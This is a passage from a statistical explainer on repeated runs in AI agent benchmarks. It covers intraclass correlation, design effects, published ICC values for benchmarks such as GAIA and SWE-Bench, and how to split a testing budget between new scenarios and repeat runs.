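The ceiling of n/rho applies when estimating the mean success rate over a population of scenarios. For a fixed set of scenarios, the variance of the mean is only the average within-scenario variance divided by nr. In the 1,000-run example, the standard error is about 1.1 points whether the fixed set has ten scenarios or 500. Every additional run helps, and there is no ceiling if the runs are independent given each p_i.

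The ranking of the plans in the table reverses when the goal is to measure success on a single scenario. If an agent's success probability on a scenario is 85%, the standard error of the estimate is 3.6 points after 100 runs and 11.3 points after ten. If there is only one run and it succeeds, the Wilson interval extends from 21% to 100%. The plan with 1,000 scenarios, which is the best of the four for estimating the population mean, is therefore the worst for finding out which scenarios the agent can handle.

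Other quantities calculated from the same runs need their own analysis. Bay and Yearick point out that the design effect is exact for the mean but not for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, because that chance depends on the whole distribution of the p_i. A comparison between two agents also needs its own rho. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on editing large code files, calculates rho from the differences between paired runs rather than from the scores.

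True dependence between runs again limits how much information repeated runs can add, even for one scenario. The limit is set by the correlation that remains once p_i is known. Bay and Yearick estimated this correlation at 0.0007 for their mathematics model, so one session's attempts at a problem would be worth at most about 1,400 independent attempts, which is far more than most testers would make. In the invented example of good and bad days, the correlation within a day is 0.36, so all the runs a tester could make in one day would be worth fewer than three independent runs.

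## How is the correlation estimated, and how large is it in agent tests?

Testers usually estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC) with an analysis of variance, which compares how much results differ between scenarios with how much they differ between runs of the same scenario. This requires at least two runs of each scenario, because a single run can't show how much repeated runs differ.

For the six scenarios with five runs each, the calculation goes as follows.

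1. The observed rates are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, around a mean of 0.567. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.913. Dividing by n − 1 = 5 gives 0.183, the variance of the observed rates.
2. Multiplying that variance by the number of runs per scenario, r = 5, gives the between-scenario mean square. It comes to 0.913 again, but only because n − 1 and r happen to be equal here.
3. The within-scenario mean square is the average variance of runs of the same scenario, which was 0.117.
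4. If all six scenarios were equally hard, the two mean squares would be about equal, because averaging r runs divides the variance by r and step 2 multiplies it back. The excess, 0.913 − 0.117, is therefore an estimate of r times Var(p_i). Dividing it by five gives 0.159.
5. The ICC is 0.159/(0.159 + 0.117) = 0.58.

Bay and Yearick recommend estimating the correlation as (MSB − MSW)/[MSB + (r − 1) MSW], where MSB and MSW are the between-scenario and within-scenario mean squares and r is the number of runs per scenario. If crashes leave the scenarios with different numbers of runs, a kind of average of those numbers replaces r. The standard version is slightly below the plain average. For example, if five scenarios have 18 runs each and five have two each, it is 9.3 rather than 10.

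The estimate can be negative when the observed rates differ by less than chance alone would produce, in which case testers usually report zero. Bay and Yearick warn of small or negative values on tests with many problems that a model always solves or never solves. That can happen if nearly all the problems are of one kind and the few exceptions are scattered, but a test that mixes always-solved and never-solved problems gives an estimate close to 1.

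### Run noise in the scenario means

The variance of the observed rates, 0.183, is too high an estimate of the between-scenario variance because each observed rate is p_i plus sampling noise from r runs. This noise adds the within-scenario variance divided by r, here 0.117/5 = 0.023, to the variance of the rates. Without subtracting it, the ICC is 0.183/(0.183 + 0.117) = 0.61 instead of 0.58. The overestimate is small with five runs but can be large with two.

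Mustahsan and colleagues give this uncorrected formula for the between-question variance in their study of GAIA and FRAMES, and it affects one of their main conclusions. They found that the ICC falls with more runs and settles by 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA levels and by about 32 on the hardest, Level 3. They use this finding to advise how many repeats to plan. They correctly attribute the fall to early estimates overstating the between-question variance, but the formula alone would cause that overstatement.

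For GPT-4o on Level 3, the reported ICC after 64 runs is 0.304, or 0.296 with the remaining run noise removed. Adding back the noise that the uncorrected formula would leave in at each smaller number of runs gives the "expected" columns below.

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o, expected | GPT-5, reported | GPT-5, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
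| 8 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

For GPT-5, the uncorrected formula predicts the reported decline almost exactly. For GPT-4o, it predicts a fall of 0.18, but the reported fall is 0.12. This difference may well be due to chance, because GPT-4o succeeded in only 6.6% of its runs on these 26 questions, which amounts to three or four successes in two runs of each. On Levels 1 and 2, the same calculation matches the reported two-run values to within about 0.01 for both models.

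The "convergence" here is therefore mostly a bias shrinking as the number of runs per question grows. With the corrected formula, estimates from two runs per question would be noisier than estimates from 64, but they would be roughly right on average.

For the six-scenario test, the design effect of 3.7 in the previous section implies an ICC of 0.68, which agrees with neither figure above. That design effect took the total variance of a run to be 0.567 × 0.433 = 0.246. This product is too small on average, by the squared standard error of the mean (0.030), because the mean of six scenarios is itself uncertain. Adding 0.030 gives 0.276, the same total as 0.159 + 0.117. The corrected design effect is 3.3, so the 30 runs are worth about nine independent ones rather than eight. With hundreds of scenarios, the discrepancy becomes negligible.

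### How uncertain is the ICC itself?

An ICC estimated from six scenarios is very imprecise. Dropping only scenario D would have changed the estimate to 0.72, and dropping only scenario F would have changed it to 0.43.

The classic 95% interval for the ICC starts from F, the ratio of the two mean squares, which is 0.913/0.117 = 7.83. The tester divides F by 3.15 to get a lower limit and multiplies it by 6.28 to get an upper one. These factors come from statistical tables of how much such a ratio varies by chance, given 5 degrees of freedom between scenarios and 24 within them. Converting each limit into an ICC with (F − 1)/(F + r − 1) gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.91.

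More runs of each scenario would barely narrow the interval. With unlimited runs of the same six scenarios and the same estimated variances, it would span 0.35 to 0.89, because six scenarios are too few to show much about how scenarios in general differ. With 60 scenarios, five runs each and the same estimate, it would span about 0.47 to 0.69.

This method assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which successes and failures don't. Bay and Yearick instead use a bootstrap, which doesn't need that assumption. A program draws as many scenarios as the test has, at random and with replacement, keeps all the runs of each one, and recalculates the ICC. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. It has to draw whole scenarios because drawing single runs would break up the clusters whose correlation it is measuring. The bootstrap doesn't make up for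 having too few scenarios.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend continuing until the standard error of the ICC is at most 0.03, but their printed formula for it seems to contain an error. For the six-by-five test it gives 0.02, which can't be right when the interval is so wide. The usual large-sample formula is

SE(ICC) ≈ (1 − rho)[1 + (r − 1) rho] × √(2/[r(r − 1)(n − 1)]),

and it gives 0.20. With a rho of 0.5, it takes about 140 scenarios to reach a standard error of 0.03 even with unlimited runs, about 250 scenarios with five runs each, and about 630 with two.

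By this formula, the GPT-4o value on GAIA Level 3 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 64 runs per question, compared with about 0.08 with eight. Running four times as many questions eight times each would have reduced it to about 0.04 with half as many total runs as the 64-run test, but the GAIA validation set has only 26 Level 3 questions. The formula assumes the data follow a bell curve, so at a success rate of 6.6% these standard errors are probably too low.

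Uncertainty in the ICC matters most when planning the next test. If a finished test ran each scenario the same number of times, a tester can calculate the standard error directly from the spread of the scenario rates, without the ICC.

### Published values

Mustahsan and colleagues report the largest collection of ICCs for agents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the GAIA validation set. They also ran eight models or model-and-tool combinations 64 times on each of 50 randomly sampled FRAMES questions. The GAIA ICCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, and the FRAMES ICCs ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 to 0.74 for GPT-4o with search.

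They also tested a "deep research" agent, which searches and reads for longer before answering, with only eight runs per question. Its values were 0.66 on FRAMES and 0.62 on GAIA. They wonder whether deliberating more slowly makes an agent more consistent. With eight runs, the uncorrected formula adds about 0.02, so the corrected values would be 0.65 and 0.60, which are not unusual compared with the others.

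Two features of the set-up probably affect all these figures. The testers stopped any query that ran past 120 seconds and counted it as a failure, so a question that always takes the agent longer than that fails every time. This tends to raise the ICC if the test also includes easier questions. A language model marked the answers, and the testers didn't check whether it would mark the same answer the same way twice. Random marking errors count as run-to-run variation and lower the ICC.

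The ICC is similar for models solving mathematics problems without tools. Bay and Yearick analysed logs, released by Brown and colleagues, in which two Llama-3 models attempted each problem up to 10,000 times. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found an ICC of 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the values were 0.48 and 0.61. Even with this many attempts, most of the bootstrap intervals extend about 0.07 either side of the estimate. The widest interval, from 0.24 to 0.54, is for the larger model on GSM8K. That model succeeds in 93% of its attempts, so the estimate depends heavily on the few problems it gets wrong.

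Zhou and colleagues found higher correlations, from 0.59 to 0.95, for 16 models writing code. They offer these values so that other testers can predict design effects for similar tests at the same temperature without new runs. With five runs per problem, the design effects range from 3.4 to 4.8.

The lowest values come from voice agents. *EVA-Bench* (2026) estimated the share of variance between scenarios (the ICC) separately for each model. It was 27% to 31% for task completion, 17% to 25% for faithfulness, and close to zero on some of the paper's nine metrics. On every metric, the variance between runs was larger than the variance between scenarios. Conversations may vary more from run to run than coding or research does, but part of the gap comes from the method. The analysis used a mixed model that removed average differences between domains before comparing scenarios, so differences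 in difficulty between domains don't count towards the ICC. An analysis that treated all the domains as one population could give a higher value from the same runs.

### Coding agents, by arithmetic

Bjarnason and colleagues don't report an ICC, but it can be calculated from their figures. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the variance of a score over repeated passes through the same 500 tasks is the average within-scenario variance divided by 500. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% across passes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

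- The within-scenario variance is 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125.
- The total variance of one run is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257.
- The ICC is 1 − 0.1125/0.2257, or about 0.50.

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, with a mean of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the same steps give 0.74.

Both estimates are imprecise. Each depends on a standard deviation from ten passes, which is itself so uncertain that the ICC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76 for DeepSWE-preview and from 0.13 to 0.88 for Devstral-2. Across all twelve combinations of model, software and temperature, the implied ICCs range from 0.07 to 0.82 and average 0.51. Chance would produce about that much variation even if the true ICC were the same for all twelve.

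The share of tasks with mixed results gives a much tighter range for the ICC. If x = p_i(1 − p_i) is the within-scenario variance of a task, the probability that five independent runs include both a success and a failure is 5x(1 − x). Since x is at most 1/4, the average of x must lie between the share of mixed tasks divided by 5 and that share divided by 3.75. For DeepSWE-preview, 37.4% of tasks would have mixed results, which puts the within-scenario variance between 0.075 and 0.100 and the ICC between 0.56 and 0.67. For Devstral-2, the ICC lies between 0.69 and 0.77.

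Assuming a distribution for the p_i narrows these ranges further. The beta distribution is a flexible choice for values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, alpha and beta, and Bay and Yearick note that its ICC is 1/(alpha + beta + 1). Fitting it to the rates at which all five runs succeed, or at least one does, gives an ICC of 0.56 to 0.62 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.71 to 0.73 for Devstral-2. So the estimates from the spread of scores are probably somewhat low for DeepSWE-preview (0.50) and about right for Devstral-2 (0.74).

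| Source | Test | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA, two agents, three levels | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES, eight models or combinations | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Calculated from Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-Bench-Verified, two agents | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Programming problems, 16 models | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Bay and Yearick | GSM8K and MATH, two models without tools | 0.41 to 0.61 |
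| *EVA-Bench* | Voice agents, task completion | 0.27 to 0.31 |

A tester planning a coding or research test without pilot data could reasonably start by assuming a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, but that guess will probably be wrong. The study mentioned earlier, of errors in an agent's own data store, found a correlation of only 0.077.

### When the clusters are configurations

Some published ICCs from repeated agent runs don't belong in this table. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. For each task, the agent had to find and run a specialist model published by other researchers. The team varied how much the agent was told, how it reasoned, how firmly it was prompted to check its work, how long it could run and which language model it used. This gave 432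 configurations per task, each run five times.

A cluster in this study is one configuration of the agent on one task. The ICC measures how much of the variation in scores on that task comes from changing the configuration. It ranged from 29% to 48% across tasks. These values are similar to those in the table, but they can't help you choose between adding scenarios and adding repeats, because the scenario stays the same throughout.

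The study does show how much an ICC can depend on which runs are included. On a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, the ICC was 29.4% for all completed runs but 6.9% after Wiedmann and colleagues excluded the 4.7% of runs that scored little or no better than a trivial answer would. Variance squares each score's distance from the mean, so a few very bad scores can dominate it. They also excluded runs that ran out of time before submitting an answer, which made up 38% of all runs on one task. Mustahsan and colleagues counted such runs as failures.

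Pooling the tasks without adjustment would raise the ICC above its value for any single task, because differences between task averages would be counted as differences between configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore subtract each task's mean before pooling. Combining an easy benchmark with a hard one in an ordinary agent test can raise the ICC in the same way.

### Two scales for the same correlation

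All the values so far are on the scale of the scores themselves. For pass/fail results, some statistical software reports the ICC on a different scale, that of log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance is 0, a 90% chance is 2.2 and a 99% chance is 4.6. A common model assumes that the log-odds of the scenarios follow a bell curve with some variance s². Its ICC is

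s²/(s² + π²/3),

where π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the logistic curve that the model uses to turn log-odds into successes and failures.

The two scales can give quite different ICCs for the same agent. Suppose the log-odds of success across scenarios have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The ICC is 4/7.29 = 0.55 on the log-odds scale, but 0.39 on the pass/fail scale. If the log-odds then rise by the same amount for every scenario, so that the mean success rate goes from 50% to 87%, the ICC stays at 0.55 on the log-odds scale but drops to 0.31 on the pass/fail scale.

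That stability makes the log-odds version attractive for comparing how varied two sets of scenarios are. But the design effect needs the pass/fail version, because the mean success rate is an average of passes and failures. With 100 scenarios and ten runs each, the pass/fail correlation of 0.39 makes the 1,000 runs equivalent to about 220 independent ones. Using the log-odds value of 0.55 would give only about 170. The log-odds version also becomes unstable when an agent always passes some scenarios and always fails others, as many agents do. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the estimate then depends heavily on the assumed bell curve.

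### Does a higher ICC mean a more reliable agent?

In a poster, Mustahsan and colleagues claim that a higher ICC indicates a stable agent and a lower one an unstable agent, and that gains in accuracy are "only trustworthy if ICC also improves". A hypothetical upgrade shows how that rule can fail.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability on half the scenarios | 90% | 90% |
| Success probability on the other half | 10% | 90% |
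| Mean success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Within-scenario variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ICC | 0.64 | 0 |

The new agent does as well as the old one on half the scenarios and far better on the rest, and its repeated runs vary as much as the old agent's. The ICC still falls from 0.64 to 0 because the scenarios no longer differ in difficulty, so the improvement would count as untrustworthy under the poster's rule.

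The ICC was developed for a different purpose than testing agents. Mustahsan and colleagues take their reliability bands ("poor" to "good") from guidelines in medical research, where the question is often whether one measurement of a patient can distinguish that patient from others. A high ICC is desirable there because it means the measurement can do so. In an agent test, scenarios take the place of patients, so a high ICC means that one run is a good guide to how hard a scenario is for this agent. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't mean that the agent is dependable.

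In the GAIA Level 3 example above, GPT-5 had the higher ICC but varied more from run to run. The table adds the two easier levels, with within-scenario variances calculated from the reported between-question variances and ICCs.

| GAIA level | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Within-scenario variance, GPT-4o | Within-scenario variance, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
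| 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.044 | 0.094 |

GPT-5 has the higher ICC on all three levels, but only on Level 1 did its results clearly vary less. On Level 2 the two agents were about equal. Mustahsan and colleagues call single-run results for GPT-4o on Level 3 essentially unreliable because of its low ICC. But over one pass through the 26 questions, run-to-run luck gives GPT-4o's score a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-5. (4.1 points is still a lot next to a success rate of 6.6%.)

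On FRAMES the error goes the other way. GPT-5 has the lowest ICC of the eight, 0.50, and Mustahsan and colleagues single it out as less stable than GPT-4o. Its within-scenario variance was higher, at 0.089 against 0.063 for GPT-4o with search. But Qwen3-235b varied most, at 0.105, even though its ICC was higher than GPT-5's, at 0.62. GPT-5's ICC is low partly because it answers most of the questions correctly, so its scores differ less between questions.

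Some of the reported differences are also too small for the data to support. On a 50-question sample of GAIA, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.745 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.756. The gap is 0.011 and each value has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the difference doesn't support Mustahsan and colleagues' interpretation that performance gains bring unpredictability.

The ICC is still a fair way to compare the consistency of agents that have the same mean success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues advise testers to report the within-question variance alongside the ICC, which would prevent most of these misreadings. However, their own results tables include only the between-question variance.

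A more direct measure is outcome consistency, from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. Wiedmann and colleagues calculate it as the average of (2p̂_i − 1)², where p̂_i is the observed success rate in scenario i. A scenario with all successes or all failures scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0. The average equals 1 minus the ratio of the within-scenario variance to its maximum, 0.25, so at a given within-scenario variance it doesn't rise when success rates differ more between scenarios.

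The formula is also biased upward, because a handful of runs often agree by luck. For the six-scenario test it gives 0.63, but with the unbiased within-scenario variance of 0.117 it gives 0.53. It also gives the highest score to an agent that fails every time, so it is only meaningful alongside the mean success rate.

The choice of scenarios can still distort either measure. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of ten scenarios. Its results are as unpredictable as possible, and its ICC and outcome consistency are both zero. If the tester adds ten scenarios that the agent always passes and ten that it always fails, both measures rise to 0.67, although the agent is just as erratic on the original ten. Comparisons of consistency are therefore safest between agents that ran the same scenarios. If testers publish the number of successes and runs for each scenario, readers can calculate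 whichever measure they need.

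## How should a fixed budget be split between scenarios and repeats?

Suppose a tester wants to estimate one agent's mean success rate over a target population and can afford 1,000 runs. If every run costs the same and new scenarios are free, the best plan is to run 1,000 scenarios once each.

With n scenarios run r times each, the variance of the mean is the between-scenario variance divided by n, plus the within-scenario variance divided by nr. The budget fixes nr, the total number of runs, so the second term is the same for every plan. The first term shrinks as n grows. A repeat and a new scenario reduce run-to-run noise equally, but only a new scenario also reduces the noise from the tester's choice of scenarios.

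Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this argument with 400 runs, in which the between-scenario variance is five times the within-scenario variance. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 questions once each would cut it by a further 47%. They call the ratio of five typical, but it implies an ICC of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured. This barely affects the conclusion, since at an ICC of 0.5 the reduction from using 100 questions instead of ten would still be 65%.

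### What single runs leave out

A tester who runs every scenario once can estimate the mean and its standard error, but not the ICC. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 runs succeed. The agent might always pass half of the scenarios and always fail the other half, or it might have a 50% chance of passing each one. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points in both cases, so the confidence interval for the mean is valid. But the tester can't tell whether a failed scenario would have succeeded on a second attempt, or how much repeats would help in the next test.

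A tester with a budget of 1,000 runs can get a rough ICC without adding any. Instead of running 1,000 scenarios once each, the tester could use 900 and run a random 100 of them twice. With a rho of 0.5, this raises the standard error of the mean only from 1.58 to 1.64 points, and the 100 pairs give an ICC with a standard error of about 0.09. One or two runs are too few to estimate an individual scenario's success rate, so aims that depend on those rates need many more runs of each scenario.

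### When scenarios cost money

Adding a scenario usually costs money because someone has to write the task, prepare the files and accounts, and build and check the scorer. If this work costs c_s per scenario and each run costs c_r, including computing and scoring, then a test with n scenarios and r runs of each costs n(c_s + r c_r). The best r for a budget C can be derived in four steps.

1. The budget pays for n = C/(c_s + r c_r) scenarios.
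2. The variance of the mean is mu(1 − mu)[rho + (1 − rho)/r]/n. Substituting for n gives mu(1 − mu)/C times (c_s + r c_r)[rho + (1 − rho)/r].
3. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, c_s rho and c_r(1 − rho), don't depend on r. The other two are r c_r rho, which grows with r, and c_s(1 − rho)/r, which shrinks.
4. The product of those last two terms is the same for every r, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting r c_r rho = c_s(1 − rho)/r and solving for r gives the optimum.

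r* = √[(c_s/c_r) × (1 − rho)/rho]

This formula doesn't include the budget or the mean success rate, so a larger budget should go to more scenarios with the same number of runs each. Costs that don't depend on n or r, such as a mock company network that all the scenarios share, reduce the budget left for scenarios and runs but don't change r*.

Suppose a scenario costs $500 to build and $5 for each run, the budget is $10,000, and mu and rho are both 0.5. Then r* is √100, or 10. The table includes fractions of a scenario so that rounding doesn't distort the comparison.

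| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Share of budget spent on building | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 99% | 11.2 points |
| 2 | 19.6 | 98% | 9.8 points |
| 5 | 19.0 | 95% | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 18.2 | 91% | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 16.7 | 83% | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 13.3 | 67% | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 10.0 | 50% | 11.2 points |

Running each scenario once gives as large a standard error as running it 100 times. The tester pays $500 for a scenario and learns very little from a single run, but doing 100 runs spends half the money on repeats that add almost nothing. Any number of runs from five to 20 gives a standard error within 2% of the smallest achievable.

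Even under the best plan, which uses 18 scenarios, the 95% interval extends about 18 points either side of the mean. Lowering the cost of building scenarios would improve precision most. If the tester could build them for $250 each without making them less representative, the best standard error would fall from 8.7 to 6.4 points. Halving the cost of a run instead would only reduce it to 8.5.

The next table shows how r* changes with the cost ratio and the ICC.

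| Cost of a scenario, in runs | r* at rho = 0.3 | r* at rho = 0.5 | r* at rho = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 20.7 |

If the value is below 1, each scenario gets one run. At a rho of 0.5, a second run is worth having once a new scenario costs more than two runs, and at 0.7 once it costs more than four or five. Bay and Yearick advise evaluators to add problems rather than samples, but they don't count the cost of writing the problems. Their advice suits mathematics questions, which exist in the thousands, better than agent scenarios that take an engineer a day to build.

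The cost of a scenario also depends on how often testers will use it. If a company builds scenarios at $500 each and runs 20 agents on them, each scenario costs $25 per agent, the price of five runs. At a rho of 0.5, r* is then about 2 rather than 10.

### A wrong guess at the ICC

Testers rarely know rho in advance, but a moderately wrong guess raises the standard error very little. In the $10,000 example, suppose the tester plans for a rho of 0.5 and uses ten runs per scenario. If rho is really 0.3 or 0.7, the standard error is at most 1% higher than with the best r. But if rho is 0.077, the value found in the study of an agent's own data store, r* is about 35, and ten runs give a standard error 16% above the minimum.

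*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials in which one treatment is given in groups and the other individually, takes a more cautious approach, using the largest plausible ICC to find the design that does best in the worst case. In the agent example, a tester who thinks rho lies between 0.3 and 0.7 would plan for 0.7 and use six or seven runs. If rho turns out to be 0.3, the standard error is about 4% higher than it needed to be.

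The ICC matters much more for how many scenarios to build. With ten runs per scenario and a mean of 50%, a standard error of 5 points requires 37 scenarios if the ICC is 0.3, 55 if it is 0.5 and 73 if it is 0.7. At the prices above, they cost from about $20,000 to about $40,000.

### Households, patients and raters

Survey statisticians worked out this rule long before anyone tested agents. Interviewers save travel by visiting several households in one area, but each extra household there adds less information. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* compares the cost of adding an area, including listing its households, with the cost of interviewing one more household there. It also describes a fuller 1953 model by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow that treats travel between areas as a separate cost. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter cite the same three statisticians'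 textbook, *Sample Survey Methods and Theory*, in *clusOpt2*. This software calculates the best two-stage sample from the cost per area, the cost per household and a measure of similarity.

The formula also appears in medicine. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) reviews trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. It gives the best group size as the within-group standard deviation divided by the between-group standard deviation, times the square root of the cost ratio. This equals r*, because the ratio of the two variances is (1 − rho)/rho. If each group costs $500 and each person costs $5, the paper's formulas give ten people in each of about 18 groups.

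*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies the rule to repeated measurements of the same patient. Recruiting a subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. Among whole numbers, four has the lowest total cost for the same precision, at 8,400 units, compared with 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one. The units needn't be money and can include inconvenience and risk to the patient.

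Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they pay people to rate a model's output, and their advice looks contradictory. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared collecting one rating for each of n documents with collecting two ratings for each of n/2. One rating per document gave more stable rankings, so the paper recommends rating more documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found instead that, when the total number of responses is fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

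*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference to what the ratings are used for. The researchers fitted a simulator to five datasets of human judgements, on subjects such as toxic comments and job-related tweets. They used it to generate simulated human answers, answers from a model that matched them, and answers from a model with added noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of responses needed to tell the two models apart.

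When Pandita and colleagues scored the models by whether their most common answer matched the human majority, one or two responses per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth, which had 12 answer categories, needed 100. When they compared the full spread of answers to each item, the best number was between 40 and 240. A mean success rate is closer to the first measure, because a single run of a scenario already gives an unbiased estimate of its p_i. Measuring a spread of answers is more like estimating every p_i separately. They conclude that more responses per item are often the better use of a budget, but this conclusion follows from the measures they favour. They haven't yet checked the simulations against newly collected ratings.

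### When there are no more scenarios to add

A tester using a published benchmark doesn't have to write its scenarios, so the best plan is to run all of them once before repeating any. After that, the rest of the budget can only go to repeats, unless the tester writes new scenarios.

Miller calculates the effect of repeats in the temperature example, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the ICC is 1/3. Using r runs per question instead of one multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/r)/3.

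| Runs per question | Variance, compared with one run | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 67% | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 44% | 3.3 points |
| No limit | 33% | 2.9 points |

Running each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. In general, repeats can remove at most 1 − rho of the variance. Doubling the number of questions would also halve the variance, but with 200 runs instead of 400.

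Miller advises choosing r so that the within-scenario variance divided by r is much smaller than the between-scenario variance. In terms of the ICC (rho), r should be several times (1 − rho)/rho. At a rho of 0.5, ten runs per scenario leave the standard error about 5% above the lowest value that more runs of the same scenarios could reach. Bay and Yearick show that the value of further runs falls quickly. At a rho of 0.1, the tenth run of a scenario is worth about a quarter of an independent run, and the hundredth is worth less than a hundredth of one. Once r is well past 1/rho, doubling it cuts the value of the next run to about a quarter of what it was.

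Repeated runs can do little to improve the precision of a small benchmark, as the hardest level of GAIA shows. On its 26 questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found a success rate of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629 for GPT-5. With one run per question, the standard error for the success rate on the wider population of questions is 9.7 points. Eight runs reduce it to 8.0, and unlimited runs to 7.7. Reaching 5 points with eight runs per question would take about 40 more questions of the same kind.

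Leftover budget can go to reworded questions instead of exact repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared three ways of allocating the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The first asked each question three times. The second asked each question once and stopped improving when the questions ran out. The third used a pilot to estimate where the variance came from, then added questions until none were left and asked them again in different wordings.

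The first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the third. If repeats added no information, having a third as many questions would make the error √3, or about 1.7, times as large, which accounts for most of that gap. With larger budgets, the third plan had about half the error of the second. Repeats would probably help more with an agent, whose results vary more from run to run than answers to multiple-choice questions do. New wordings also slightly change what the score measures, because it becomes an average over wordings as well as questions.

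In a second experiment, Messing studied safety ratings by language models and found that the choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance. Using three wordings and three rating models cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the basic design. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the basic design. When a language model does the scoring, adding a second scorer may therefore be a better use of the budget than adding a second run.

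### Repeats on a fixed set

If the tester only wants the mean for a fixed set of scenarios, adding new ones would change the mean being estimated. Every scenario needs at least one run, because otherwise the estimate depends on which scenarios were left out. After that, only more repeats can improve precision, and their number can vary by scenario.

With r_i runs of scenario i, the variance of the mean is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/r_i over all the scenarios, divided by n². An extra run of scenario i lowers its term in the sum by roughly p_i(1 − p_i)/r_i². If that saving is larger for one scenario than for another, moving a run from the second to the first reduces the total. The best allocation therefore makes the savings equal, so r_i should be proportional to √[p_i(1 − p_i)], the standard deviation of a single run. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. (If some runs cost more than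 others, r_i should also be divided by the square root of the cost.)

Scenarios with a p_i near one half get the most runs. A scenario at 20% or 80% should get 80% as many runs as one at 50%, and a scenario at 1% or 99% should get 20% as many.

Suppose a fixed set has 100 scenarios, and the agent's success probability is 50% on 30 of them and either 1% or 99% on the other 70. Running every scenario five times gives a standard error of 1.28 percentage points. Running the 30 uncertain scenarios 12 times each and the others twice each also takes 500 runs, but it lowers the standard error to 0.99 points. Matching that with the same number of runs for every scenario would take about 840 runs.

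The same reallocation would hardly improve an estimate for a target population. If half of those 70 scenarios are at 1% and half at 99%, the standard error for the population falls only from 4.3 to 4.2 points, because most of that error comes from having just 100 scenarios.

### A pilot first, then the rest

Both kinds of allocation depend on numbers that the tester doesn't have at the start, so it makes sense to spend the money in two stages. For a target population, the plan could go like this:

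1. Build a first batch of scenarios, chosen in the same way as the rest will be, and run each three to five times.
2. Record what the scenarios and runs actually cost, and estimate mu and rho.
3. Calculate r*, then the number of scenarios that the budget allows or the target precision requires.
4. Build the remaining scenarios, and bring every scenario, including those in the first batch, up to the same number of runs.

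The pilot runs count towards the final result, so little is wasted. If the first batch is small, the estimate of rho will be poor, but a rough estimate is enough to choose r*. In the $10,000 example, if the true rho is 0.5 and the pilot estimate is 0.3 or 0.7, the resulting error in r raises the standard error by less than 1%. The total number of scenarios is more sensitive to rho, so it's worth calculating it for a range of rho values.

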